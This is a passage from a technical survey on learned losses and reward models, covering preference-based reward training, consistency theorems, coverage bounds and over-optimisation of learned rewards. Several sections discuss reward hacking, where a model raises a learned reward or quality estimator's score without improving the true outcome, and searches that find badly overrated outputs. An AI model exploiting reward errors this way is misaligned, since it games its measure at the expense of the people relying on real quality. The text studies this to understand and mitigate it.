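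The choice depends only on the sign of the slope, so a single run should score close to 1 or −1. An average of 0.77 would mean that about nine runs in ten went right, and an average of −0.77 that about nine in ten went wrong.

In this task, x fully determines an item's value, so the covariance in the lemma is zero and even the per-example weights are consistent. The task therefore doesn't test the benefit expected from the theorem, and the differences in the table have to come from how the losses behave when the model cannot fit the data.

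Changing the sampled predictions restored performance. Adding noise to the true values produces predictions that no linear model would make. The line with slope −0.5 never predicts a value above 0.5, while the true values go up to 3.5. *Leaving the Nest* instead samples from models trained with an ordinary loss, so the weights reflect mistakes that such models actually make. This is a matter of coverage, meaning how well the outputs seen in training represent those that come up in use.

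The 2022 experiments had already suggested this. Shah and colleagues compared five forms of learned loss on the advertising task. Near the true labels, all five matched the decision loss about equally well, with average errors between 0.0092 and 0.0106, but the resulting models' scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.92. On the trained models' predictions, the errors ranged from 0.0086 to 0.0558. The loss with the smallest error on those predictions gave the best decisions, and the one with the largest error gave the worst. Five losses on one task are limited evidence, but accuracy near the labels clearly did not predict how good the decisions were.

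For a known linear objective, there is a more direct remedy. Let V(v) be the highest utility that any decision achieves if v is correct, and let d(v) be the decision that achieves it. For a small h, the ratio [V(v + hy) − V(v)]/h approximates the true utility of d(v), so it can stand in for the target loss during training. Gupta and Huang (2024), in *Decision-Focused Learning with Directional Gradients*, use this idea to develop losses whose approximation error vanishes as the data grow. Minimising them leads to the best policy in the model class, even if no model in the class is correct. For Cubic Top-K, that policy would come from a line with a positive slope. The guarantee still assumes that training finds the minimum, and the ratio is a difference of two convex functions, which need not be convex.

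### Regressing the score of each output

Predict-then-optimise methods require a list of numbers that determines the value of every decision. A more general approach is to learn the value of each output directly. Let s(z, y) = −L(z, y) be the score of output z when the truth is y. Training shows a network the input x and a candidate z, and fits r̂(x, z) to the observed score by squared error. Since the mean minimises squared error, the best possible r̂(x, z) is m(x, z), the average of s(z, Y) over training pairs with that x and z. If the candidate z carries no information about Y beyond what x already gives, then

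m(x, z) = E[s(z, Y) | x] = −J(z|x).

An exact decoder then returns the Bayes-optimal output for any target loss, linear or not. In the newsvendor problem, the learned score is −100 for an order of 50 and −50 for an order of 100, so the decoder correctly chooses 100. Deep value networks take this approach. They learn to predict measures such as the overlap between a proposed image region and the true one.

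Besides the usual three idealisations, the result needs scores that measure the target loss, so it doesn't cover annotators who only say which of two outputs they prefer. The candidates must also include every possible output, because squared error doesn't constrain r̂ at outputs that never appear in training.

The condition that z carries no extra information about Y is easy to violate. One natural way to violate it is to make candidates by corrupting the true output, much as Shah and colleagues add noise to the true labels. In the earlier example of the blurred photograph, the truth is 00, 10 or 11 with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If each candidate is made by flipping every true label with probability 0.1, a perfect regression learns the following.

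| Candidate | True expected mistakes | Expected mistakes learned from corrupted truths |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 11 | 1.1 | 0.13 |
| 01 | 1.3 | 1.05 |

The best output, 10, falls to third place. When 00 appears as a candidate, it is usually an unaltered copy of the truth, so its learned score is almost perfect, while 10 is more often a corrupted version of 00 or 11. Candidates at decoding time are not made by corrupting a true answer, so the learned scores no longer apply. Generating candidates from x alone, or weighting each one to make it independent of the truth, avoids the problem.

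### Learned energies as training losses

A learned score can also train another network, which then produces outputs without search. SEAL, a framework Lee and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a predictor on a weighted sum of cross-entropy and an energy computed by a second network. One version keeps the energy network fixed, and another updates it as the predictor improves.

*QE-EBM* (Yoo and Lee, 2024) applies the method to machine translation. Its energy is minus the score from COMET-KIWI, a model that estimates the quality of a translation without using a reference translation. COMET-KIWI's developers fitted it to human ratings by regression, so an ideal version would give the expected rating of each translation. The gradient of the score passes back through COMET-KIWI into the translation model.

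Even with an ideal estimator, the mixture of losses affects which output comes out on top. Suppose cross-entropy has weight α and the energy has weight β, and the energy is exactly J(z|x). If p(z) is the probability that z is the true output, the best unrestricted predictor gives z the probability

q(z) = αp(z) / (λ + βJ(z|x)),

with λ chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. For the photograph, the most probable output under q is 00 if β is below 1.3α and the Bayes-optimal 10 if β is above it. The combined loss is therefore consistent for this example only if the energy has enough weight. Yoo and Lee lower α and raise β during training, which moves in the right direction.

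They found large gains where training data were scarce. For English to Mongolian, the fixed estimator raised BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 4.2 to 6.6. For English to German, which had far more data, the fixed estimator lowered BLEU from 24.2 to 23.7, while the updated one raised it to 25.3.

Yoo and Lee warn that a model can learn to raise a fixed estimator's score without translating better. Their results show only faint signs of this. For Marathi, the fixed estimator's score rose by 3 points while BLEU fell by 0.2, but two other quality measures improved. For German, the estimator's score fell slightly along with BLEU, so the lower BLEU isn't explained by the model learning to raise the estimator's score.

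Updating the estimator has a drawback in theory, because it trains the estimator to distinguish human references from the model's translations. If this training reached its optimum, the energy would become minus the log-probability of the human reference, plus a constant. The best-scoring output would then be the most probable reference instead of the translation with the highest expected rating. For the photograph, that output would again be 00. Yoo and Lee update only small added layers of the estimator, so theirs probably remains somewhere between predicting ratings and this optimum.

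## Is a reward model trained on preference comparisons consistent?

Most reward models for language models learn from comparisons instead of numerical scores. An annotator picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. In the ideal case, a model trained with the standard loss gives the highest score to the response that wins most often against the responses in the training data. Mohri and Zhong proved in 2026 that no useful bound guarantees this for neural networks, but their proof relies on an extreme case.

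### From comparisons to scores

The Bradley–Terry model, published by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952, assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a true reward r⋆(x, y), and that annotators prefer y to y′ with probability

P(y beats y′ | x) = σ(r⋆(x, y) − r⋆(x, y′)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

An annotator has a 50% chance of picking either response when their rewards are equal, a 73% chance of picking the one whose reward is higher by 1, and an 88% chance if it is higher by 2. Let Δ = r̂(x, y) − r̂(x, y′) be the difference between the learned rewards of responses y and y′ to prompt x, and let w be 1 if the annotator picks y and −1 otherwise. Training minimises the pairwise logistic loss log(1 + e^(−wΔ)), so it is logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out.

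Suppose a share η of annotators prefers y. The expected loss on this pair is

η log(1 + e^(−Δ)) + (1 − η) log(1 + e^Δ).

Its derivative with respect to Δ is σ(Δ) − η, so the minimum is at Δ = log(η/(1 − η)), the log-odds of the preference. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, these log-odds equal r⋆(x, y) − r⋆(x, y′) for every pair at once, and the minimiser is

r̂(x, y) = r⋆(x, y) + c(x).

The comparisons can't determine the constant c(x), because it cancels in every difference. It doesn't affect decoding, because the decoder compares outputs for a single x and the gradient of c(x) with respect to y is zero. However, it makes comparing raw scores across prompts meaningless.

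In the photograph example, suppose r⋆ is minus the expected number of wrong labels. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 55% of annotators then prefer 10 to 00, and the log-odds of that preference equal the difference in reward, 0.2. So the ideal reward under this model contains the size of each difference as well as its sign.

Real data sets fall far short of this ideal. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts them with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where 130 language models had each played more than 26,000 matches on average. In reward modelling, N responses typically come with only N/2 comparisons, so each response appears once and the network has to infer everything else from similarities between responses.

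Sun and colleagues prove that a network trained on preference comparisons converges to the true preference probabilities if the reward is a smooth function of a fixed embedding of the text. The rate depends heavily on the embedding's dimension d. With d = 1,000 and a combined smoothness exponent of 2, the main factor in their bound shrinks as n^(−2/1002), so halving it would take about 2^501 times as much data. The same error in probability also causes a larger error in the reward difference when one response nearly always wins, about 25 times as large at a preference of 99% as at 50%.

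### Does the best reward put outputs in the right order?

An exact decoder needs only the order of the scores, so Sun and colleagues aim for "order consistency", which means that the learned reward ranks any two outputs in the same order as the true reward. They prove that if the learned reward agrees with the annotations on at least 1 − δε of pairs, with ε below 0.15, and annotators are accurate enough on all but a fraction κ of pairs, then the learned reward agrees with the true order on at least 1 − 4ε − κ − δ of pairs.

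This bound is too loose to use. If annotators err on 5% of pairs, even a perfect reward agrees with only 95% of the labels, so δε must be at least 0.05. The sum 4ε + δ is then at least 0.89, so the theorem guarantees the right order on at most 11% of pairs, while random guessing would get half of them right. The simulated annotators in Sun and colleagues' experiments had error rates between 5% and 38%.

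With unlimited data, one can instead compare the reward with the best possible agreement. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for any "classification-calibrated" loss, such as the logistic loss. Such a loss is Fisher consistent for a single yes/no question. The paper's theorem states that the reward minimising the loss ranks outputs in the same order as the true reward, provided that the majority always prefers the output with the higher true reward and that every pair can appear in the data.

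As stated, the theorem is too broad. Its proof treats the score difference on each pair as if it could be chosen separately, but three outputs have only three scores between them. Under the Bradley–Terry model this causes no trouble for the logistic loss, since one set of scores matches all the log-odds. Without that model the theorem can fail. Suppose the data contain each pair of A, B and C equally often:

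| Comparison | Share preferring the first | Share predicted by the best reward |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| A against C | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| B against C | 0.99 | 0.81 |

The majority order is A, B, C, so the theorem's assumptions hold. But the logistic loss is lowest at scores of about 0.78 for A, 1.47 for B and 0 for C, which rank B first.

To see why, set the derivative of the loss with respect to one output's score to zero. If both responses in each comparison are independent draws from the same distribution, the result is

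E_b[σ(r̂(a) − r̂(b))] = E_b[p(a, b)],

where b is a random response from that distribution and p(a, b) is the share of annotators who prefer a to b. The right side is the win rate of a against a random training response. The left side increases with r̂(a), so the scores rank the outputs by win rate. In the example, B wins 74% of its comparisons and A only 51%.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reproduces Siththaranjan and colleagues' 2024 proof of this result for a finite list of outputs. It identifies the order with the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks candidates by their total pairwise victories. According to *Differential Voting* (2026), the logistic loss likewise gives the majority's choice on a single pair but behaves like a Borda count when summed over many alternatives.

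The logistic loss is Fisher consistent even when the Bradley–Terry model is false, provided the target loss is the probability of losing to a random training response. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) supports this choice of target by proving that win rate, up to an increasing transformation of the preference probabilities, is the only evaluation of a generative model that respects both the preferences and how often each response occurs.

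Win rate can still rank outputs differently from the expected loss J. It depends on which outputs are compared, so A overtakes B if C rarely appears in the training data. It also doesn't measure the size of a difference. Suppose one output makes one fewer mistake than another in 60% of cases and five more in the remaining 40%. Annotators who can see the truth prefer the first output 60% of the time, although it makes 1.4 more mistakes on average.

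Sun and colleagues also try the simpler method of training a classifier to predict whether a response won its comparison without looking at the opponent. The classifier estimates the win rate directly, so its ideal ranking of responses is the same. They ran more than 12,000 experiments in which existing reward models labelled the comparisons in place of annotators, and each newly trained reward model was used to pick the best of 500 sampled responses. The Bradley–Terry loss did better than the classifier when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but worse when the labels were noisier.

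For noisy labels, Nishimori and colleagues favour "symmetric" losses, where ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is constant. With these losses, random label flips leave the minimiser unchanged. On comparisons of handwritten digits with 40% of labels flipped, a model trained with a symmetric loss ranked 68.8% of test pairs correctly, compared with 58.3% for the logistic loss. With unlimited data, random flips wouldn't change the logistic reward's order either, because they move every win rate towards one half without changing the order of the win rates. The gain therefore has to come from how the losses behave with limited data and real networks.

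### When the preferences form a cycle

Suppose a third of annotators rank three outputs in the order A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two-thirds of all annotators then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No scores for the three outputs can match all three majority preferences.

All three outputs have the same win rate, so minimising the logistic loss gives them equal scores. The loss is then log 2, or 0.693, while a model with a separate number for each pair could reach 0.637. More data or a larger network won't remove the difference of 0.057, because it comes from using one score per output. In H-consistency terms, this is a minimisability gap, and here it remains even if the reward can be any function of x and y.

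The Bradley–Terry model can also fail when preferences contain no cycle. Zhang and Ranganath note that if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the model requires A to beat C 77.8% of the time, so any other rate contradicts it.

One alternative is to treat the choice of output as a game between two players, each trying to produce the response that annotators prefer. For the cycle above, the solution is to pick A, B or C at random with equal probability, since no opponent then wins more than half the time. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* is named after this kind of solution. A decoder then has no single best output to find, so it makes little sense to certify one output against the others. Zhang and Ranganath also find that methods which optimise win rate directly do worse in practice than theory suggests, because the optimisation is difficult.

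### A negative result for restricted models

The results so far assume that the reward can be any function. Mohri and Zhong study rewards restricted to a set H. Their target loss is the ranking error, the share of misordered comparisons, and they look for a function Γ that satisfies the H-consistency bound given earlier.

They assume that for any two responses, some model in H scores the first higher and another scores the second higher, and that H contains the model that scores everything zero. Their main assumption is that for every ε > 0, there are two different responses whose scores differ by less than ε under every model in H. They call this equicontinuity, although their definition is weaker than the usual one. Their intended example is a pair of near-synonyms.

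Under these assumptions, they prove that any Γ that is non-decreasing, continuous at zero and valid for all distributions must satisfy Γ(t) ≥ 1 for every t. Since the ranking error can't exceed 1, such a bound is vacuous.

The proof uses a distribution with a single pair, on which everyone prefers y′ to y and all score differences are smaller than ε. Some model ranks the pair correctly, so the lowest ranking error is 0. The zero model gives both responses the same score, which by convention counts as choosing y, so its ranking error is 1. Its surrogate loss is log 2, and no model can get below log(1 + e^(−ε)). With ε = 0.01, the zero model is therefore within 0.005 of the minimum loss despite having the worst possible ranking error. Both minimisability gaps are zero because there is only one pair. Letting ε shrink to zero gives Γ(0) ≥ 1, and because Γ never decreases, it is at least 1 everywhere.

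The convention for ties does not matter. By assumption some model strictly prefers y, and its score difference is also smaller than ε. Its surrogate loss is therefore within ε of the minimum, and it is wrong under any convention.

The choice of distribution matters a great deal. Suppose near-synonyms make up only a small share s of the pairs. On every other pair, the annotators agree and some model scores the preferred response at least 2 higher. Misranking such a pair then gives a loss at least log 2 − log(1 + e^(−2)) = 0.57 above the lowest achievable. If the surrogate excess, including the minimisability gap, is 0.01, at most s plus 2% of all pairs are misranked, and misranking near-synonyms is usually harmless.

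The theorem also concerns the excess loss, not the loss itself. Mohri and Zhong's proof doesn't support the claim in their abstract that driving the surrogate loss to zero can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high. Their plain-language summary for ICML makes a similar claim. The zero model's loss is log 2 (about 0.693), the same as guessing. Every misranked comparison has a loss of at least log 2, so the ranking error can't exceed the loss divided by log 2. If the loss is 0.1, the ranking error is at most about 14%.

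The main assumption doesn't fit every network either. It fails if H contains all positive multiples of its models' scores, as it does when the last layer's weights are unbounded, because score differences on any pair can then be arbitrarily large. It also fails with finitely many possible responses, since the smallest achievable difference over all pairs is then above zero. It holds on a relaxed output space if all the networks share a limit on their slope, because two points can then be arbitrarily close together, but annotators never compare such points.

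None of this contradicts consistency over all functions. An unrestricted reward can separate the single pair by any amount, so the lowest possible loss falls to 0. The zero model is then 0.693 above the minimum instead of 0.005, and the ordinary bound √(2t) allows an error of 1 there. Even in the restricted set, a model that minimised the loss exactly would rank the pair correctly. The theorem rules out a single bound for near-minimisers that works for every distribution.

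### Requiring a margin

Mohri and Zhong's first fix requires every model in H to separate every pair of responses by at least a margin γ. H must also contain models that achieve differences of exactly γ in either direction. They apply the result to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward network. DPO's loss is Φ(u) = log(1 + e^(−βu)), where β sets the scale.

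If a share η ≥ 1/2 prefers y, a model that misranks the pair has a difference of −γ or lower, while another model in H achieves +γ. The misranking raises the expected loss by at least

(2η − 1)(Φ(−γ) − Φ(γ)) = (2η − 1)βγ,

and raises the ranking error by 2η − 1. The excess ranking error is therefore at most 1/(βγ) times the excess surrogate loss. With β = 0.1 and γ = 2 the factor is 5, so if the minimisability gaps are zero, an excess loss of 0.01 allows at most 0.05 of excess ranking error.

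The condition is very demanding. If all scores must be at least 2 apart, the scores of a billion possible outputs must span about two billion. Mohri and Zhong acknowledge that a continuous network cannot meet the condition if the higher-scoring of two responses changes as the prompt varies continuously, because the score difference must then pass through zero. No function can meet the condition on the relaxed space that gradient decoding uses, because that space has uncountably many points and only countably many numbers can be at least γ apart.

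The question is easier for a finite set of comparisons. If the labels never conflict and the network can rank them all correctly, multiplying its scores by a large enough number produces any margin we like. Mohri and Zhong prove that driving the loss to zero then gives zero ranking error. With n equally weighted comparisons, each misranking adds at least (log 2)/n to the average loss, so the loss cannot approach zero while any misranking remains. But the result covers only those comparisons, and real labels often conflict because annotators disagree.

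Their more practical repair puts the margin in the loss, which becomes Φ(wΔ − γ), and leaves H unrestricted. The bound then has a factor of 1/Φ(−γ) and an extra term, the margin approximation gap:

A = E[lowest shifted loss on each pair]/Φ(−γ) − E[lowest ranking error on each pair].

The gap vanishes if perfect ranking is possible and scores can grow without limit, but otherwise it can be large. In the single-pair example with β = 1, γ = 2 and differences of at most 0.01, A is 0.996, so the new bound is as vacuous as the old one. Noisy labels are also a problem. If 75% of annotators agree on a pair, A is about 0.45 even for an unrestricted reward, while the excess ranking error on that pair cannot exceed 0.5. A larger margin lowers A towards 0.25 but not below it.

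### What the experiments found

Mohri and Zhong also propose SA-DPO, which makes the margin proportional to the difference in meaning between the two responses. They compared it with DPO and with SimPO, an earlier method that uses a fixed margin and drops DPO's reference model. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 20,000 UltraFeedback comparisons labelled by GPT-4, and Qwen2.5-7B on a smaller set from Argilla. They split the test pairs at the median difference in meaning. Each figure below is the average ranking accuracy over five runs.

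| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, different in meaning | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| UltraFeedback, similar in meaning | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| UltraFeedback, most ambiguous fifth | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| Argilla, different in meaning | 77.4% | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Argilla, similar in meaning | 72.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |

The margins helped, mostly on the ambiguous pairs. DPO, which has no guarantee according to the theorem, was only 2 to 3 points behind on most pairs. On 200 prompts, an automatic judge preferred SA-DPO's responses to DPO's 58.5% of the time, give or take about 7 points.

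On 100 artificial pairs of near-identical responses, SA-DPO separated the scores much more than DPO did, with an average difference of 6.32 compared with 1.70. Plain DPO has no margin, and adding even a small one pushes the scores further apart. Mohri and Zhong nevertheless take the experiment as evidence that SA-DPO relaxes the separation between near-identical responses, because its loss fell to 0.003 while DPO's stalled at 0.17.

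The other experiment used human comparisons and a margin of 1 to compare losses that differ in how steeply they penalise large violations. The logistic loss reached 71.6% accuracy, a squared loss 94.5% and a cubic hinge loss 99.7%. Mohri and Zhong don't say whether they measured accuracy on the training pairs, but they probably did, since human labels are too noisy for a model to predict 99.7% of new ones.

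### What can be measured on a trained reward

The ranking error is easy to estimate on comparisons kept out of training. With 10,000 of them, the estimate is within 1.4 percentage points of the true value at 95% confidence, for any network and training loss. But the ranking error is an average over pairs like those in the test set, so it can be low even if the decoder picks a bad output.

We can also test calibration. Among pairs where the reward predicts a 70% preference for one response, about 70% of annotators should prefer it. This tests the scale of the scores, which ranking accuracy ignores. Doubling every score leaves the order unchanged but raises a predicted 73% preference to 88%. Calibration alone isn't enough, since a reward that gives every response the same score predicts 50% for every pair and is perfectly calibrated if the responses appear in random order.

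Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, tested reward models on RewardBench 2, where a model picks the best of four responses. They turned the four scores into probabilities and measured the average distance between predicted and actual frequencies. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions, perhaps because a small error there can ruin a whole response. Thies and colleagues also prove that correct probabilities for every pair don't guarantee correct probabilities for complete rankings.

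Score differences can also be observed directly. Mohri and Zhong measured how many test pairs their Qwen models separated by a target margin. The DPO model separated 58.0% of pairs, the SimPO model 63.0% and the SA-DPO model 72.3%, so none came close to meeting the strict condition behind the 1/(βγ) bound.

Training a network gives only an upper bound on the lowest risk that any network in H could achieve, because H may contain a better one. The minimisability gaps also depend on this lowest risk, which is unknown. Mohri and Zhong prove that the surrogate gap is zero if the Bradley–Terry model holds and the true reward belongs to H, but a finite sample of comparisons can't establish either condition.

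Repeated labels partly avoid this problem. If several annotators judge each pair, their disagreement can be used to estimate the minimum logistic loss that any function could reach. Let t be the amount by which the network's held-out loss exceeds that minimum. On pairs like those in the test set, the network's ranking error is then at most √(2t) above the lowest possible, whatever H is. For example, a held-out loss of 0.58 and a minimum of 0.56 would give a limit of 0.2.

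## Does a small average error make the top-scoring output a good one?

A small average error doesn't guarantee that the top-scoring output is good, because errors in the learned reward can give a bad output the highest score. Training makes the learned reward accurate on average over the training outputs, but the excess risk in the three-term inequality depends on the errors at two outputs, the decoded one and the best one. For a known loss, the error in one predicted vector limits both errors. A general reward network has no such vector, so both errors can be large while the average stays small.

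### One misplaced output in 1,000

Suppose an input has 1,000 possible outputs, and a learned reward ranks them perfectly except that it puts the worst one at the top. Of the 499,500 pairs of outputs, only the 999 that include this output are misordered, so the ranking error is 0.2%. An exact decoder still returns the worst output every time.

The mean squared error can also be small when the top-scoring output is bad. If the true rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and the learned reward is exact except that it scores the worst output just above 1, the mean squared error is about 0.001. The decoder still picks the worst output and loses 1 in true reward, the largest possible loss.

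Some errors are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that is too high by the same constant everywhere, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Underrating the worst output is also harmless. Errors do harm when they rank a bad output above a good one, and a search for the highest score tends to find these errors. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

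### Coverage

How much error the decoder can find depends on how far its outputs differ from the training outputs. Let μ(y|x) be the probability of output y in the training data for input x, and let π(y|x) be the probability that the decoder returns it. Suppose that no output is more than C times as likely under π as under μ. If e(y) is the reward's error at y and ε² is its mean squared error over the training outputs, then

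E_π[e(y)²] = Σ π(y|x) e(y)² ≤ C Σ μ(y|x) e(y)² = Cε².

The mean absolute error is at most the square root of the mean squared error, so

E_π|e(y)| ≤ √(Cε²).

C varies greatly between decoders. Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs independently from μ and returns the one with the highest learned reward. It can return y only if y is among the n draws. The probability of that is at most nμ(y|x), so C is at most n for any reward. A gradient decoder with a fixed starting point always returns the same output ŷ for a given input x, so C is 1/μ(ŷ|x). The table gives the bound for ε² = 0.0001, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.01.

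| Decoder | C | Bound on mean error |
|---|---|---|
| One random draw from μ | 1 | 0.01 |
| Best of 100 | At most 100 | 0.1 |
| Best of 10,000 | At most 10,000 | 1 |
| Gradient decoding of 30 yes/no labels, μ uniform | About 1.07 billion | 328 |
| The same before rounding, μ uniform on the continuous space | No finite value | None |

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a bound of 1 or more is useless. The 30-label decoder would need a mean squared error of about 10⁻¹¹ for a bound of 0.1. Before rounding there is no bound, because a smooth distribution over a continuous space gives every point a probability of zero. Spreading the final point randomly over a cube of side 0.1 would make C finite, but in 30 dimensions C would be 10³⁰.

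Bounding the other error in the inequality, at the best output z⋆, also requires coverage. Applying the same argument to an imaginary decoder that always returns z⋆ gives C = 1/μ(z⋆|x). If z⋆ makes up only one in 10,000 training outputs, its error could be as large as 1, and the decoder might not return it.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure coverage by the average of π/μ over the decoder's outputs instead of the maximum, and get the same square-root bound. They also prove that a better decoding algorithm can't eliminate the problem. For any algorithm and any C from 16 up to the largest value that μ allows, there is a case where the algorithm does at least ¼√(Cε²) worse than some policy with coverage C. With C = 100 and ε² = 0.0001, the loss is at least 0.025.

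### Searching harder with the same reward

Drawing more samples raises the chance of including a good output, but also the chance of including a badly overrated one. Suppose that 99% of outputs are worth 0.1 and scored correctly, while the other 1% are worth 0 but score slightly above the rest. The mean squared error is about 0.0001. A single random draw is worth 0.001 less on average than an ordinary output. Best-of-100 sampling includes at least one worthless output 63% of the time and then returns it, so the average loss is 0.063, not far below the coverage bound of 0.1.

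Errors are often less harmful than in this worst case. If all outputs were equally good and the errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01, the top-scoring output among 1,000 samples would be overrated by only 0.032 on average, while the coverage bound allows 0.32. But the mean squared error is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to determine which kind of error a network has.

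Huang and colleagues show that best-of-n can be suboptimal even with the ideal n. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its worst-case loss shrinks as ε^(2/3), while the best possible algorithm achieves ε when coverage is good. For ε = 0.01, these are 0.046 and 0.01. Their alternative returns output y with probability

μ(y|x) × max(0, (r̂(x, y) − λ)/β),

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1 and β controls the amount of caution. An output's probability relative to μ grows only in proportion to its score above λ, and it can't exceed roughly the highest possible reward divided by β. This limits C however many samples the algorithm draws. With the right β, the method matches the lower bound up to a constant, but choosing that β requires knowing both the coverage and the reward's error.

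Another way to limit the search is to draw every proposal from the original language model. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation*, cut the current response at a random point and have the model rewrite the rest. They always accept the new version if its learned reward is higher, and sometimes if it is lower. With four initial samples and 12 rewriting steps, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B-Base on 500 mathematics problems from 69.0% to 79.2%. A limited search with an imperfect reward can therefore considerably improve actual accuracy.

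### Training on the decoder's own outputs

One can add the decoder's outputs to the training data instead of keeping the decoder close to that data. *Deep Value Networks Learn to Evaluate and Iteratively Refine Structured Outputs* (Gygli, Norouzi and Angelova, 2017) does this for gradient decoding. Its main task is to mark which pixels of a photograph show a horse, and the output is a 32 × 32 mask of 0s and 1s. The target score is intersection over union (IOU), the number of pixels in both the predicted and the true mask divided by the number in at least one of them.

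A deep value network takes the photograph and a candidate mask and predicts the mask's IOU. Gradient decoding passes through masks with fractional values, so Gygli and colleagues extend IOU to these masks. For each pixel, the smaller of the predicted and true values counts towards the intersection and the larger towards the union. They fit the network to the observed scores with a cross-entropy loss. Like squared error, this loss is lowest when the prediction equals the mean score, so an ideal network would predict the expected IOU of every mask, including fractional ones. The decoder starts from an all-zero mask, follows the gradient for about 30 steps while keeping every value between 0 and 1, and then rounds.

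Gygli and colleagues tried several sources of candidate masks for training the network. They used masks that the gradient decoder produced during training, the true masks, random masks chosen to favour high IOU, and adversarial masks. To make an adversarial mask, they followed the gradient of the training loss upwards until they reached a mask whose IOU the network predicted badly.

| Masks used in training | Mean IOU on test images |
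|---|---|
| Decoded masks and true masks | 76.7% |
| Decoded masks and random masks | 80.8% |
| Decoded masks and adversarial masks | 81.6% |

Random and adversarial masks were clearly more useful than true masks alone. True masks cover the best output but not the outputs near it, while the other two kinds show the network many imperfect masks. The difference between random and adversarial masks is small, and Gygli and colleagues give no error bars. All three versions include decoded masks, so the comparison doesn't show how much those contributed.

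Training on decoded masks brings C close to 1 for the current network, but each update changes the scores and can lead the decoder to different masks. The choice of training masks must also be weighed against the condition for score regression, that a candidate must carry no information about the truth beyond what the input gives. Decoded masks meet this condition because the decoder uses only the photograph and the network. The other kinds of training mask depend on the true mask and can bias the scores, though the bias should be small when the photograph leaves little doubt about where the horse is.

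With predictions combined over 36 crops of each image, the value network reached 84.1%, compared with 78.6% for a network that used the same convolutional layers to predict each pixel directly. On photographs of faces, the direct network labelled 95.4% of image regions correctly and the value network 92.4%. Gygli and colleagues suggest that direct prediction is good enough for faces because they have simpler shapes. On one text-tagging task, the value network had an F1 score, which penalises both missed and spurious tags, of 37.1, compared with 34.4 for a network with the same architecture trained with the structured hinge loss.

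### True and learned rewards as optimisation increases

Experiments on language models show over-optimisation more directly, because researchers can increase the search gradually and track both the learned reward and the true one. In 2023, Gao and colleagues treated one large reward model as the true, or "gold", reward and trained smaller reward models on its judgements. As they optimised harder against a smaller model, the gold reward first rose and then fell.

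Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found the same pattern on questions with checkable answers, so their true reward did not come from another network. They sampled up to 512 responses per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and used a learned reward to pick one. They also tested a penalty for unusual responses. They trained a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The penalty for a new response is the second network's error in predicting those features.

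| Test set | Learned reward, best n | Learned reward, n = 512 | Reward and penalty, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the highest-scoring of 512 responses was almost never correct. The penalty recovered much of the lost accuracy. But on the two harder sets, the penalty worked better alone than with the learned reward, so using the reward at n = 512 made the choice worse.

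More training data helps, but the gains diminish quickly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 comparisons. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on these labels, then used each one to choose the highest-scoring of n responses to each of 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For each reward model, they recorded the highest average gold reward at any n. This peak grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of training comparisons. For the smallest model, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M, so the data barely distinguish between the two logarithmic curves.

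Aouad and colleagues also give a simple theoretical reason. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the highest of 2M normally distributed rewards is only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the mean. If every response is relevant to every prompt, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises their upper limit on the gain from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. The theory assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, so comparisons give no information about responses outside the data. Real reward models generalise to new responses, so the close fit is somewhat surprising.

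Searching a continuous space can move outputs much further from the original distribution than choosing the best of many samples. In *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models*, Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) add random noise to a language model's last internal layer and repeatedly shift the noise towards values that gave high rewards. They measure the distance from the original model by the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π/μ) over the outputs produced, where μ is here the original model. C is at least e raised to the KL divergence. One setting reached a divergence of 19.3, so C was at least 240 million, compared with at most 1,024 for the best of 1,024 samples. Another reached 140.9 but did not improve the learned reward, which was −2.15 instead of −2.12.

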